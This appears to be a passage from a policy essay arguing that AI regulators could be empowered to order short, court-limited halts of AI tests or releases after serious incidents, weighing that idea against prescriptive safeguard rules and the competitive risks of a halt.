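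Bailey's argument is strongest against rules that prescribe particular safeguards. A regulator who had ordered developers to install a certain kind of barrier in 2025 might have created false confidence by July 2026. The argument is weaker against letting officials order a halt, because they can make a company stop until it understands a failure without prescribing the fix. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works this way inside the company.

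The competitive risk of a halt depends on how long it lasts and which developers it covers. A developer that stops alone may lose customers to a rival that continues, which is a reason to apply the same rule to every developer. A common rule can't remove the risk that foreign developers catch up, but a delay of a few weeks would shrink a lead much less than an indefinite ban would. Officials can also make mistakes, and stopping a useful model can harm people too. A law could limit that risk by letting a regulator suspend a dangerous test or release for a short, fixed period after a serious incident, and by requiring a court's approval for any extension. Investigators could use that time to examine the records and the proposed fixes before the agents run again.
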